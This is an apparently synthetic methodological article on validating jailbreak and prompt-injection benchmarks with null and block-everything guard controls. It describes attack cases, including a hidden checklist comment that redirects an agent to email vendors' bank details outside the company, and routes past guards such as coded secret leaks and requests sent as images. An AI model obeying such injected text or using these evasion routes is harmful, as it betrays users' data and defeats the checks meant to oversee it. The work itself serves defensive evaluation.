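# Validating Jailbreak and Prompt-Injection Benchmarks with Negative Controls

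## How an attack benchmark produces its score, and what a control tests

Researchers use attack benchmarks to measure how often attempts to get around a large language model's restrictions on what it will write or do succeed. A benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks plus the software that runs each attack and counts the successes, usually reported as a percentage called the attack success rate (ASR). A low ASR is evidence for the model's defence, but a benchmark with a broken part can also score zero. Researchers can tell a real zero from a broken benchmark the way other experimental sciences check their instruments, by using controls, which are extra runs whose correct result the experimenter knows in advance.

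### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has tried to prevent, such as a phishing email. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes it as an attack by the model's own user. Some jailbreaks are well-chosen instructions, such as telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's". Others are odd-looking strings of characters that a search program has optimised against the model.

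Prompt injection targets applications built on a model. The application's developer gives the model standing instructions, known as the system prompt. The model receives those instructions, the user's messages and any documents it reads as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for someone else. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models connected to tools that let them send mail, query databases or move money.

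*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to open a checklist for new vendors and confirm that each vendor is in the company's database. The checklist contains a comment that a human reader would not see, with an instruction to look up the vendors' bank accounts and email them to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the data leaks and the user sees only a completed checklist.

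Sources disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a list of security risks kept by a non-profit foundation, says it is. The foundation's August 2026 list ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, objected in *Adversarial Machine Learning* when an earlier edition of the NIST report put the two together. For anyone building a benchmark, the practical difference is that a successful jailbreak usually produces forbidden text, while a successful injection against an agent usually causes an action.

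### One attack, from text to count

To test the checklist attack, the harness (the software that runs the benchmark) first sets up a simulated office with files, a mailbox and a database, and writes the hidden comment into the checklist. It then passes the user's request to the agent and records what happens.

A guard, which is a classifier or filter meant to block attacks, may check the text first. It can block the text, let it through or, in some designs, rewrite it. If the guard lets the comment through, the target model (the model or agent that the attacker is trying to misuse) reads the checklist with the comment in it. The target model then either carries on checking vendors or starts an email to the attacker. A guard can also work as an output filter, inspecting the target model's reply or proposed action before it takes effect. Shaw's harness puts its defences at this stage, between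 the agent's request to use a tool and the execution of that request.

The judge comes last. It is the program, classifier or model that decides whether the attack succeeded. For the checklist attack, a few lines of code can check whether the agent sent an email to an address containing "vendor-check". AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that puts agents into simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings, has similar judges. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), they examine the final state of the environment and the log of tool calls. Judging is harder in jailbreak benchmarks because someone or something has to read the reply. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) used another language model, Llama-3-70B, with written instructions for judging. Both kinds of judge usually return a yes or no for each attack, and the harness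 counts the yeses.

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an arena that pits an attacking program against a defending one. When the guard blocks an attack, the target model still generates a response, which the judge scores but the arena never delivers. This score gives some evidence of how dangerous the blocked attack was. The arena also logs which of four events ended each round: the guard blocked the input, the guard altered the reply, the target model refused on its own, or the attack succeeded.

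### The score and its complement

If the harness runs n attacks and the judge records k successes, then

ASR = k / n

defence rate = 1 − ASR = (n − k) / n

An attack success rate (ASR) of 0% is the same result as a defence rate of 100%, although the second sounds more impressive. Any fault that keeps the ASR at 0% therefore also keeps the defence rate at 100%.

The two rates add up to one only if every attack gets one of two grades, but Shen and colleagues use three. Rounds get the middle grade, and count towards neither rate, when the attacker missed the declared objective but the target model revealed other confidential material. Before they added this grade, the arena's reported score for one thirty-round battle added up to 27.

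Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the ASR as the fraction of attacks *judged* successful. They separate the judge from the true success criteria, which they model as an "oracle" that experimenters generally cannot consult. Experimenters want to know how many attacks succeeded, but k only counts how many the judge marked as successful.

### Two things called detectors

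The word "detector" causes confusion because it can mean either a guard, which detects attacks in order to stop them, or a judge, which detects successful attacks in order to count them. Their misses move the ASR in opposite directions. If a guard misses every attack, the ASR stays where it would have been with no guard, but if a judge misses every success, the ASR is zero.

A product's name doesn't reliably show whether it is being used as a guard or a judge. LLMJudge, one of the defences in Shaw's harness, is a guard: a second model that reviews each tool call and can block it. Llama Guard is a safety classifier built for use as a guard, but Chao and colleagues also tested it as a judge. On 300 prompts and responses labelled by human experts, it missed 60.9% of the real jailbreaks. A benchmark that used it as a judge would have left those successes out of its score on that set, even with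 no defence running.

### What can produce zero successes in 100 attacks

Suppose someone runs 100 attacks against a guarded model and the judge records no successes. Each of the following mechanisms could produce that result, and published work has examples of them.

- The guard works. In a six-round run by Shen and colleagues, a third-party guard blocked every attack before it reached the target model.
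- The target model refuses unaided. Shen and colleagues had a thirty-round run with the same defence rate, 100%, in which the guard blocked nothing and the model turned down all thirty attacks by itself. They now also report an "attributed" defence rate, which counts only the rounds that the guard blocked or filtered. It was 100% in the six-round run and 0% in the thirty-round one.
- The attack never arrived. Shaw audited a benchmark whose harness inserted an attack only if a free-text field matched one of four exact strings. For 39 of 43 attacks it did not match, so the harness inserted nothing, gave no warning and counted the run as an attack anyway. (A scoring error elsewhere kept that benchmark's published rates high, so the loss did not even show up as a suspicious zero.)
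- The agent does nothing. In tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports an ASR of zero under the default system prompt. The logs showed that the agent often put off financial actions when the details were incomplete. An agent that holds back from making payments also holds back from paying the attacker, so the experimenters changed the prompt to tell it that it had enough information to act.
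- The attack is weak. Chao and colleagues ran an automated jailbreaking method called PAIR against the model Llama-2 and got 0%. Another method, which combines a hand-tuned template with random search, got 90% against the same model on the same set of forbidden requests.
- The judge cannot record a success. If the success condition names a tool that does not exist in the environment, no action by the agent can ever satisfy it. Shaw's harness refuses to run such a scenario. Shen and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which the attacker fully achieves a goal that the scoring does not recognise and goes down as having failed.

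A little arithmetic makes it clear why the score cannot separate these. Leave aside false alarms by the judge. The expected ASR is then a product of probabilities, each one conditional on the attack having survived the steps before it:

ASR = P(arrives) × P(passes the guard) × P(target model carries it out) × P(passes the output filter) × P(judge records it)

Suppose every attack arrives, the guard stops half of them at random, the target model carries out 40% of those it reads, there is no output filter, and the judge catches 90% of successes. The ASR is then 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.18, or about 18 successes in 100. If any factor is zero, the ASR is zero whatever the others are, so the score alone can't identify which factor was zero. Three of the causes in the list (a refusing model, an idle agent, and a weak attack) even share the third factor. They differ in their remedies, which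 are respectively a more compliant model, a prompt or toolset that lets the agent act, and a better attack.

More detailed reporting can separate some of the possible causes of a score. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) sorts outcomes into refusal by the model, partial delivery of malicious content, interception by the agent's defences, and penetration. These categories distinguish a model that refuses from a defence that works, but none covers attacks that never reached the model. *MetaPI* (2026) addresses this by also reporting an "effective ASR", which excludes attacks confirmed not to have reached the place where the agent would read them. Neither scheme helps if the judge can't recognise a successful attack, and checking for that requires a test case with a known answer.

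### Negative and positive controls

A negative control is a run in which the experimenter replaces the thing under test with something known to have no effect. A positive control is a run in which the effect is known to be present, so a working test must detect it. For example, a laboratory that screens blood for a virus also tests a sample of clean fluid, which should come back negative, and a sample containing the virus, which should come back positive. If the sample containing the virus comes back negative, the laboratory cannot trust any of that day's negative results.

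Drug regulators' standard text on experiments that find no difference is ICH E10, an international guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration published as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). Its central term is assay sensitivity, which it defines as a trial's "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment".

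The guidance introduces the term to address a problem in trials that compare a new drug with an established one. When patients do equally well on both, the drugs may both have worked, or neither may have. Drugs accepted as effective for depression, anxiety and several other conditions regularly fail to beat a placebo, even in well-run trials. The remedy is to give a third group of patients a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect a drug effect, and the new drug's similar performance is evidence that it works. Otherwise, the trial doesn't show whether the new drug works.

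As with the two drugs, two guards that both score 0 out of 100 may have stopped every attack, or the attacks might have failed even without them.

The FDA guidance's passage on side effects is a closer parallel, because it also concerns a harm that did not appear. A company may argue that its drug does not cause an adverse event because the event was no more common on the drug than on placebo. Under the guidance, interpreting that result requires knowing that the event would have been observed if the drug had caused it, so the trial should ordinarily include another treatment that does cause the event. The equivalent in a benchmark is an attack that does succeed, run under conditions where the judge should record the success.

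In a trial meant to show that a drug beats placebo, sloppiness hurts the sponsor, because patients who skip their pills, or who would have recovered anyway, shrink the difference the sponsor hopes to find. In a trial meant to show *no* difference, the same sloppiness helps the sponsor, and the guidance warns that the motive to prevent it may be much weaker. A team testing its own guard is in this second position, because lost attacks, stalled agents and overlooked successes all lower the ASR, which is the result the team hopes for.

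The guidance allows a trial to omit a placebo group if similar past trials reliably detected the effect. The equivalent for a benchmark would be a published success rate for the same attack on the same unguarded model. That rate seems a poor substitute for a new measurement when a company keeps updating the model. Chao and colleagues tried what was then the most popular template on a public jailbreak site. It succeeded 90% of the time on the open model Vicuna and never on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which they thought was probably because OpenAI had patched those models against it. Anyone who relied on the template's reputation to test a guard in front of GPT-4 would have credited the guard with blocking an attack that already failed without it.

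### Why a null guard is both kinds of control

The benchmark's version of the placebo is a null guard, which lets everything through. People call the null-guard run either a negative control or a positive control, and both names are correct because they refer to different parts of the test.

A run with a null guard is a negative control for the defence. The null guard has no effect, so the difference between this run and the one with the real guard measures what the real guard contributes. The same run is a positive control for the attack and the judge. With no guard blocking them, attacks that work on this model should succeed, and a working judge should record them. In the product above, a null guard sets the guard's factor to one (and the output filter's too, if the null guard replaces both), so a score above zero means that all the remaining factors are above zero.

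Suppose the null-guard run gives 60 successes in 100 attempts and the run with the real guard gives none. The null-guard run shows that the attacks reached the agent, the agent acted on them and the judge could record a success, so the real guard's zero can be attributed to the guard, at least against these attacks. If the null-guard run also gives zero, the real guard's zero is no evidence that the guard works.

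The null-guard run is a positive control for the attack and the judge only if there is independent reason to think that the attacks work on the bare model. Otherwise, a score of zero could mean either that the test is faulty or that the model resists these attacks. A score above zero is reassuring only if the judge is not counting failed attacks as successes. Checking this requires a separate negative control, such as a run with the attack removed. Shen and colleagues used a near-inert guard, which has very little effect, so that they could interpret the zeros elsewhere in their results.

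In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, a defence that checks an agent's tool calls against a set of privilege rules, in three of AgentDojo's settings. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time in banking, 58.3% in Slack and 0.0% in the office setting. With Progent, the rates were 1.9%, 10.8% and 0.0%. A zero could mean a broken pipeline, so they read the log of a representative office task. The agent had opened a calendar entry containing the injected instruction, ignored the instruction and answered the user's question. They concluded that the zero was genuine and came from how this small model handles requests to read and summarise. Because the office attacks also failed without Progent, that setting could not show whether Progent blocks attacks, and they judged the defence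 on banking and Slack alone.

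## Replacing the guard with one that does almost nothing

AgentDojo's office tasks could not show whether Progent blocks attacks, because the attacks failed there even with no defence running. A team testing its own guard can check for this problem by repeating the run with a null guard, which blocks nothing, and seeing whether the attacks still fail. A guard that blocks everything is also useful, because any attack recorded as successful against it points to a fault in the harness.

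### The swap and its predictions

The experimenter keeps the attacks, the target model and the judge the same and changes only the guard. A full set has four runs.

| Run | In the guard's place | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | Nothing; the harness skips the step | The undefended baseline |
| Null guard | A stub that answers "allow" to every input | The undefended baseline again |
| Real guard | The guard under test | Somewhere from zero to the baseline |
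| Block-everything guard | A stub that answers "block" to every input | Zero |

The null-guard run tests wrapper code that the no-guard run skips. The harness still sends the text to the guard, waits for an answer, parses it and acts on it. If the wrapper truncates long attacks or treats a slow answer as a block, the ASR falls below the no-guard baseline even though the null guard blocked nothing. The same fault then affects the real guard's score.

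If attack success returns to the baseline with the null guard, the wrapper is not stopping attacks by itself. If the baseline is at or near zero, the guard has few or no successful attacks to stop (a floor effect), and the experimenter needs a more compliant target model or a better attack before drawing any conclusion about the guard.

Let N be the ASR with the null guard and G the ASR with the real one, on the same attacks. For a guard that only blocks or passes text,

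share of otherwise successful attacks that the guard stops = 1 − G / N

When N is zero the formula divides by zero, which is the floor effect in algebraic form.

This share can be very different from the guard's block rate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tests the open model Vicuna-7B without a safeguard and with each of seven safeguards in turn. On a shared set of 800 attack prompts, the bare model's ASR was 73.5%. A dedicated guard model cut it to 1.4%, so it stopped about 98% of the attacks that would have succeeded. The paper repeats the test on Llama-2, which refuses far more readily. There, a probe (a small classifier that reads the target model's internal activations) blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but almost the same attacks succeeded with the probe as without it, because most of those it blocked would have failed anyway.

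A null-guard run will rarely match the baseline exactly. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their judge changed its verdict 4.7% of the time when given the same response twice. The target model also gave a different response to 6.3% of repeated prompts, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Their undefended ASR was 74%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 79%, so a null guard scoring 72% would count as a return to baseline.

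*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same plan to agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, swapping the guards while keeping the agent fixed. It counts the instructions that get past a guard separately from the harm that follows, because an agent sometimes fails to carry out a harmful instruction. Only the harm count is comparable with an ASR.

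### Why the attacks must stay the same

Many attack programs write new attacks for every run, so runs with and without a guard aren't directly comparable. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a nuclear control room staffed by five language-model agents, where an attack succeeds if the plant loses a critical safety function. With ten optional guard layers off, attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions against a team running on GPT-5.4-mini and 36.4% against one running on Claude Haiku 4.5. With all ten on, the rates were 20.2% and 38.5%. Taken at face value, these rates suggest that the guards helped the GPT-5.4-mini team and slightly hurt the Claude Haiku 4.5 team.

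But the attack program generated new attacks for each model, so, as Lee and colleagues point out, these rates reflect both the model's robustness and chance differences in the attacks. When they replayed 149 recorded sessions word for word against four models, GPT-5.4-mini (11.4%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (8.7%) switched order. (The replayed sessions were a selected subset, so only the order is comparable with the earlier figures.) Their "no guardrail" setting also keeps a rule-based check on which actions need approval, so it is a null control for the ten optional layers but not for the whole system.

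An attacker that tunes its prompts to each guard causes the opposite problem, making a guard look more harmful than it is. One safeguard Alotaibi and Ahmed tested scrambles the prompt in several ways, collects the target's replies and returns one from the majority. On Llama-2, the ASR was 15% with no guard and 50% with this one. When the bare and guarded models were given the same prompts, taken from the search against this safeguard, their ASRs were 42% and 53%. Most of the original 35-point gap came from the search, which had found prompts that also worked better on the bare model.

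Replaying fixed attacks solves this for the control, but it does not measure what an attacker who adapts to the guard could achieve.

### A guard that blocks everything

With a guard that blocks every input, the ASR should be zero. If it isn't, attacks may be reaching the target by a route the guard doesn't cover. For instance, the harness may pass the guard the user's messages but not the documents the agent opens. Alternatively, the harness may be ignoring the guard's answers, or the judge may be counting failures as successes.

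The two stubs are most useful together, because their scores mark the ends of the range in which the real guard's score has to fall. If "allow everything" and "block everything" give the same ASR, the score doesn't depend on the guard, so the benchmark can't measure how well the real guard works.

The block-everything run also shows how easy it is to get zero successful attacks. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guards that decide whether an agent has permission for an operation such as a refund. The harness carries out the operation only if the guard returns a usable "allow". In one run, a guard built on the model Qwen3.5-9B had to write out its findings and evidence in a set structure, and it let through none of 80 forbidden operations. But it had correctly denied only 22 of them. In the other 58 cases, the harness had failed to parse its reply.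 The guard also let through just 10 of 80 permitted operations. When the experimenters forced its replies into a valid format, it let through 71 permitted operations and still no forbidden ones.

Neither stub would have caught this fault, because a stub always answers in the right format. The fault showed up in a log that recorded the guard's "no" answers separately from cases where it gave no usable answer.

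### The ACEA experiment

Shen and colleagues included a nearly inert guard in their experiment with ACEA, the arena that pits an attacking program against a defending one. The target in each battle is a chatbot holding invented secrets, such as account numbers and override codes, so real leaks can be checked against a list. They used the same attacking program throughout. It picks a technique such as roleplay, a pretext such as an audit or an emergency, and a form of pressure, then has a language model write a prompt that combines them.

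The three-stage guard checks the input for suspicious patterns, then uses a language model to score its harmful intent and blocks any input that scores above a threshold. Its last stage redacts confidential data in the target's reply. The minimal guard uses a language model to answer a single yes-or-no question about the input and blocks the input if the answer is "no". Each guard ran on a large Mistral model and on one roughly forty times smaller.

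They ran these four combinations against up to four targets, for thirty rounds per pair. The ASRs were as follows.

| Guard | Model behind the guard | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage | Large | 0.000 | 0.033 | not run | 0.000 |
| Three-stage | Small | 0.000 | 0.000 | not run | 0.000 |
| Minimal | Large | 0.044 | 0.000 | not run | 0.633 (19/30) |
| Minimal | Small | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.700 (21/30) |
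| Minimal, with Target 1 told to be permissive | Small | 0.100 | | | |

The platform did not record which model served as each target, so Shen and colleagues worked it out afterwards by matching the times of the battles against a log of model calls. More than one pair confirms that Target 1 was GPT-4o, and the same is true for Target 4, the small Mistral model. Targets 2 and 3 were apparently Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, but the evidence is weaker. The paper puts each of those two models in only one pair, which is hard to reconcile with the four results it gives for Target 2.

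The minimal guard helps interpret the zeros. Attacks got past it in 21 and 19 rounds on Target 4, so Shen and colleagues conclude that the zeros elsewhere in the table reflect saturation, meaning that the defence has reached the best score the test can give, rather than the arena failing to detect successful attacks.

### Reading the zeros one target at a time

That conclusion holds for only part of the table. A control applies only to runs that share its conditions, including the target model, so each column needs its own control.

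On Target 4, the control shows that the three-stage guard was responsible for the attacker's zero successes. Replacing the minimal guard with the three-stage one, with the rest of the setup unchanged, cut the attacker's successes from 19 to zero for the guard's large version and from 21 to zero for its small version. The successes against the minimal guard show that attacks could get through, that the target would reveal its secrets, and that the judge could record it. "Saturation" is also the right word for the zeros, since the test can no longer distinguish the three-stage guard's large and small versions.

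One weakness is that the attacks were not identical. The attacking program was the same, and Shen and colleagues wiped its memory before each pair, but within the thirty rounds it could learn from earlier ones. An attacker that succeeds early against a weak guard can learn from successes that an attacker facing a strong guard never has. This probably doesn't account for all of a gap of 21 to nothing, but it might account for a gap of two or three rounds.

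On Target 2, the minimal guard also scored zero with both models behind it. The only success in 120 rounds came against the three-stage guard with the large model, which should have been the strongest of the four. We can't conclude anything about the guards from this column, because the target seems to have refused nearly everything by itself, which left the guards no room to show a benefit. The single success does show that the judge could record one in that run. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about the target in their discussion, writing that measuring a guard's contribution requires a permissive one. Their "saturation" therefore seems to cover both a guard that stops everything and a target that refuses everything, and only the first is evidence that the guard works.

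Target 3 has no zero results to interpret. The only test there used the minimal guard with the small model, and the attacker succeeded once in thirty rounds. Even if the attacker never succeeded against the three-stage guard, the difference would be a single round.

Target 1 falls in between. Here Shen and colleagues ran every combination three times, so 0.044 works out at 4 successes in 90 and 0.133 at 12 in 90, against none in 90 for each version of the three-stage guard. The minimal guard does rise above zero, which is some support for the guard's zeros. But the three runs behind the 0.133 came out at 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200. Had they run that pair once and drawn the middle result, the control would have read zero and the column would have looked just like Target 2. Nearly every other cell in the table is a single run. (How many rounds it takes to trust a zero is a matter of probability,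 and comes later.)

The attacking program was also in a different state for Target 1 than for the other three targets. This doesn't affect comparisons within the Target 1 column, but when Target 1 is compared with any other target, both the attacker's state and the target differ.

This matters for their attempt to loosen a target by instruction. ACEA has a setting that tells the chatbot how easily to give way, from refusing under any pretext to over-sharing under pressure. If it worked, experimenters could fix floor effects without switching to a different model. On the most permissive setting, Target 1 scored 0.100 against the weakest combination, compared with 0.133 at the default. Shen and colleagues contrast this with the 0.700 that the same guard gave on Target 4, and conclude that the instruction is no substitute for a different model. However, the two scores come from different attackers,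 and runs vary between 0.000 and 0.200, which could easily obscure a modest effect of the instruction. Still, the instruction clearly did not turn GPT-4o into a target on which guards could be compared.

The run files also don't identify the judge, a language model different from those behind the attacker and the guard. The successes on Target 4 show that the judge in those runs could record a success. Applying this to the zeros on Targets 1 and 2 assumes that the same judge scored both sets of runs, which the files don't confirm, and that it scored GPT-4o's and Gemini's replies as accurately as the small Mistral model's.

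### Scoring the attacks that a guard blocks

ACEA scores the target's undelivered replies to blocked attacks, which is a second way to find out what a guard contributes. This doesn't need a separate null-guard run, because each blocked round already shows what the target would have said without the guard. The judge gives one harm score to what the user would have seen and another to the target's raw reply. If the raw reply to a blocked attack is harmful, the guard stopped the attack, but if it is a refusal, the attack would have failed anyway.

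The method has limits, most of which Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Scoring a reply that was never delivered may overstate the danger in a deployed system. If the guard rewrites an attack instead of blocking it, the target answers only the rewritten version, so the round has no undefended measurement. The target's replies also vary at random, so each raw reply is a single sample. The paper's results table gives only the ASR, so readers can't use the raw scores to settle the question about Target 2.

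The arena's attributed defence rate is simpler because it is just the share of rounds that the guard blocked or filtered. The thirty-round battle with a defence rate of 1.000 and an attributed rate of 0.000 used the minimal guard. The defence rate alone would have made that guard look perfect, even though it blocked and filtered nothing.

But the attributed rate allows the reverse mistake. It counts blocks, whether or not the attack would have succeeded, so a block-everything guard scores 1.000. The probe that blocked 514 of 800 doomed prompts on Llama-2 would score 0.64. A stricter count would credit the guard only with rounds in which it blocked the attack and the raw reply achieved the attacker's goal. ACEA collects what this would need, at least for guards that don't rewrite. (*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) divides refusals between guard and model in yet another way.)

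### Near-inert or null?

Shen and colleagues used a minimal guard, although a null guard would have been simpler. One advantage of a minimal guard is that it calls a real model and returns its answer, so it tests the whole wrapper, including the parts where replies can arrive late or garbled. ACEA also rejects any defender that declares no guard, but a stub that declares one and always answers "allow" would presumably be accepted.

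The drawback of a near-inert guard is that nobody knows in advance how much it blocks. The main experiment had no undefended run, so the 0.700 on Target 4 could mean that the attacker succeeds 70% of the time and the guard stopped nothing, or that the attacker succeeds more often and the guard stopped some attacks. In a separate battle, an independently published attack tool beat the minimal guard in 23 of 26 rounds on the permissive target, so the guard stopped at most three of those attacks. This is reassuring, but the main experiment used a different attacker.

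How much this matters depends on the control's result. A filter that occasionally blocks can only reduce the number of successful attacks. If attacks succeed despite it, they would have succeeded at least as often with a null guard, so the control is sufficient. This is why the missing baseline does little harm on Target 4. If no attacks succeed with the near-inert guard, though, the target may have refused them, or the guard may have been less inert than its designers thought. A null guard rules out the second explanation, as does a reported attributed defence rate of zero.

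A guard with a simple design isn't necessarily inert. The NeMo Guardrails self-check also consists of a single yes-or-no question to a model. When Jing and colleagues ran it on Qwen3.5-9B, it let through no more than 17 of 80 forbidden operations, but in repeat runs with different generation settings, it let through most of them. It would therefore have been a reasonable near-inert control only in the repeat runs. A better candidate in their study was Qwen3Guard, a classifier for harmful content that they included as a control because it has no rules about permissions. It allowed every lawful operation and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

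Whether a guard is inert also depends on the attack. One of the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It blocked none of 100 fluent attack prompts but all 100 prompts that contained an optimised string of odd characters. Against the fluent attacks, five of the seven left the ASR between 72% and 75%, compared with 74% undefended, so any of the five could have served as the near-inert control. They could tell this only because they had also run the model with no guard.

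A guard that doesn't change the ASR may still change the model's replies. One of those five was an instruction that primes the target to refuse. The ASR with it was 75%, yet on the shared prompts it changed all but 3 of the target's 800 replies. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 39%. It is acceptable as a control for the ASR, but it would be a badly misleading substitute for "no guard" in any comparison of usefulness.

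Controls that alter the target model can err in the other direction. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons to a model's weights or activations on stories and advice that illustrate Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models. As a control, they trained matching add-ons on a handbook about careful work with no ethical content. The control made jailbreaks succeed more often and made the model refuse fewer harmless requests. If they had used it as their only baseline, they would have credited the real add-on with repairing damage that the control had caused. They reported every result against the untouched model, so the effect was visible. The control was still useful, because subtracting it from the real add-on removed whatever the two kinds of training had in common and left a stronger defence.

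It is probably best to run a true null whenever the harness permits and to treat a near-inert guard as an extra. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend starting with two runs that need little compute, the attack on the undefended model and a set of harmless requests to the same model, to check that attacks sometimes succeed and harmless requests sometimes get an answer. On Llama-2, where only about 15% of attacks succeeded, the safeguards became indistinguishable in several of their comparisons. To avoid this problem, Lowet and Kurzeja kept only the fixed single-prompt jailbreaks that worked on the undefended model at least 10% of the time.

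A null guard can miss a fault that appears only when the real guard is running. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and tested it with an adaptive attacker. With no defence, the chatbot revealed its entire instructions within 25 rounds. When they added a filter that blocks any reply containing text from those instructions, they recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. By the reasoning so far, that zero is valid because the undefended chatbot did leak.

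However, the scoring program also looks for leaks by matching text. If the chatbot spelled a secret out letter by letter or put it into a simple code, both the filter and the scorer would miss it. Deep and colleagues mention this weakness. The undefended run can't reveal it, because a chatbot with no filter leaks its secrets in plain text, which the scorer catches. The attacker is also unlikely to find it, because it refines the prompts that score highest and a coded leak scores nothing. So the 15,000 attacks show that no secret leaked in plain text, but not whether any leaked in another form.

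## Guards that give the same answer to everything

Many tests of guards leave out the target model. The tester gives the guard inputs that people have labelled as attacks or as benign, and counts how often the guard agrees with the labels. The two stubs, one that allows everything and one that blocks everything, are useful here too, because they show what score a guard can get without using its input. Some real guards behave like one of the stubs, at least on some inputs.

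### What the two stubs score

A guard that gives every input the same answer is a constant classifier. Its scores depend only on the share of attacks in the data, written π. Testers usually report some of the following:

- recall, the share of attacks that the guard flags
- the false-positive rate, the share of benign inputs that it flags
- precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks
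- accuracy, the share of all inputs that it classifies correctly
- F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1. Its precision is π, because a share π of everything it flags is an attack. Putting these into the formula gives

F1 (always flag) = 2π / (1 + π)

A guard that flags nothing has a recall, false-positive rate and F1 of 0, and an accuracy of 1 − π.

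| Share of attacks (π) | Always flag: accuracy | Always flag: F1 | Never flag: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On a balanced set, a guard that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67. On realistic traffic, where attacks are rare, a guard that never flags anything can have 99% accuracy. On data that contains only attacks, the guard that flags everything scores perfectly on every metric the data can support.

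Data of this kind is common. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collected public datasets for training and testing attack classifiers. Of the 17 used for the main results, six contained only attacks and five contained only benign prompts. On each of those 11, one of the stubs would get every input right.

Always flagging is also the strategy with the highest F1 for a guard that ignores its input. A guard that flags a random share q of inputs has precision π and recall q, so its F1 is 2πq / (π + q). This rises with q and peaks at q = 1, where it equals the always-flag score. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own guard, reports this baseline as 84.44% for its mix of 16 public benchmarks, which implies that about 73% of the inputs were attacks. A guard with an F1 of 85% on that mix would look respectable in a results table, but it would score only 0.56 points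 higher than a guard that flags everything.

### Discrimination

A simple measure on which both stubs fail is discrimination:

discrimination = share of attacks flagged − share of benign inputs flagged

A guard that always flags scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that never flags scores 0 − 0 = 0. A guard that flags at random also scores about zero, because it flags about the same share of both groups. Unlike accuracy and F1, this score doesn't depend on π. A perfect guard scores 1, or +100 points.

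A guard's measured discrimination depends on which benign inputs the tester chose. *0%, 45%, or 99%* reports that WildGuard, an open guard model, blocked all of 100 harmful requests, 13 of 100 ordinary benign requests, and 78 of 100 benign requests selected to be hard for a guard. Its discrimination was +87 points with the ordinary benign requests and +22 with the hard ones. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the same guard on benign requests that match the harmful ones in topic. WildGuard blocked 45 of 100, for a discrimination of +54. All three figures are valid, but a discrimination figure means little unless the tester says where the benign inputs came from.

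Two guards with the same discrimination can also differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise. A guard that flags 60% of attacks and 10% of benign inputs scores +50, and so does a guard that flags 50% of attacks and no benign inputs. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the first guard raises about a hundred false alarms for every attack that arrives, and the second raises none. Discrimination is therefore a good way to detect constant classifiers but a poor way to choose between guards that pass that test.

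### Text guards and requests in pictures

WildGuard can score +87 points on text and still be a constant classifier on other kinds of input. *0%, 45%, or 99%* tests it alongside Llama Guard 3, which also accepts only text, and GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts text and images, as do the target models. The experimenters sent each request twice, once as text and once as a picture of the same words with a fixed neutral sentence in the text field. They used no other disguise. The table gives the number of requests blocked out of 100.

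| Guard | Request sent as | Harmful | Harmless, ordinary | Harmless, hard | Discrimination (ordinary / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 13 | 78 | +87 / +22 |
| WildGuard | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 1 | 10 | +80 / +71 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 14 | 76 | +85 / +23 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Picture | 99 | 11 | 81 | +88 / +18 |

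The two text guards missed every harmful picture and blocked none of the 200 harmless ones. They gave the same answer to all 300 inputs, whereas an inaccurate guard gives different inputs different answers, but too many of them are wrong. If the experimenters had tested only harmful requests, a reader might have seen the 100% miss rate and concluded that the guards are bad at recognising harmful pictures.

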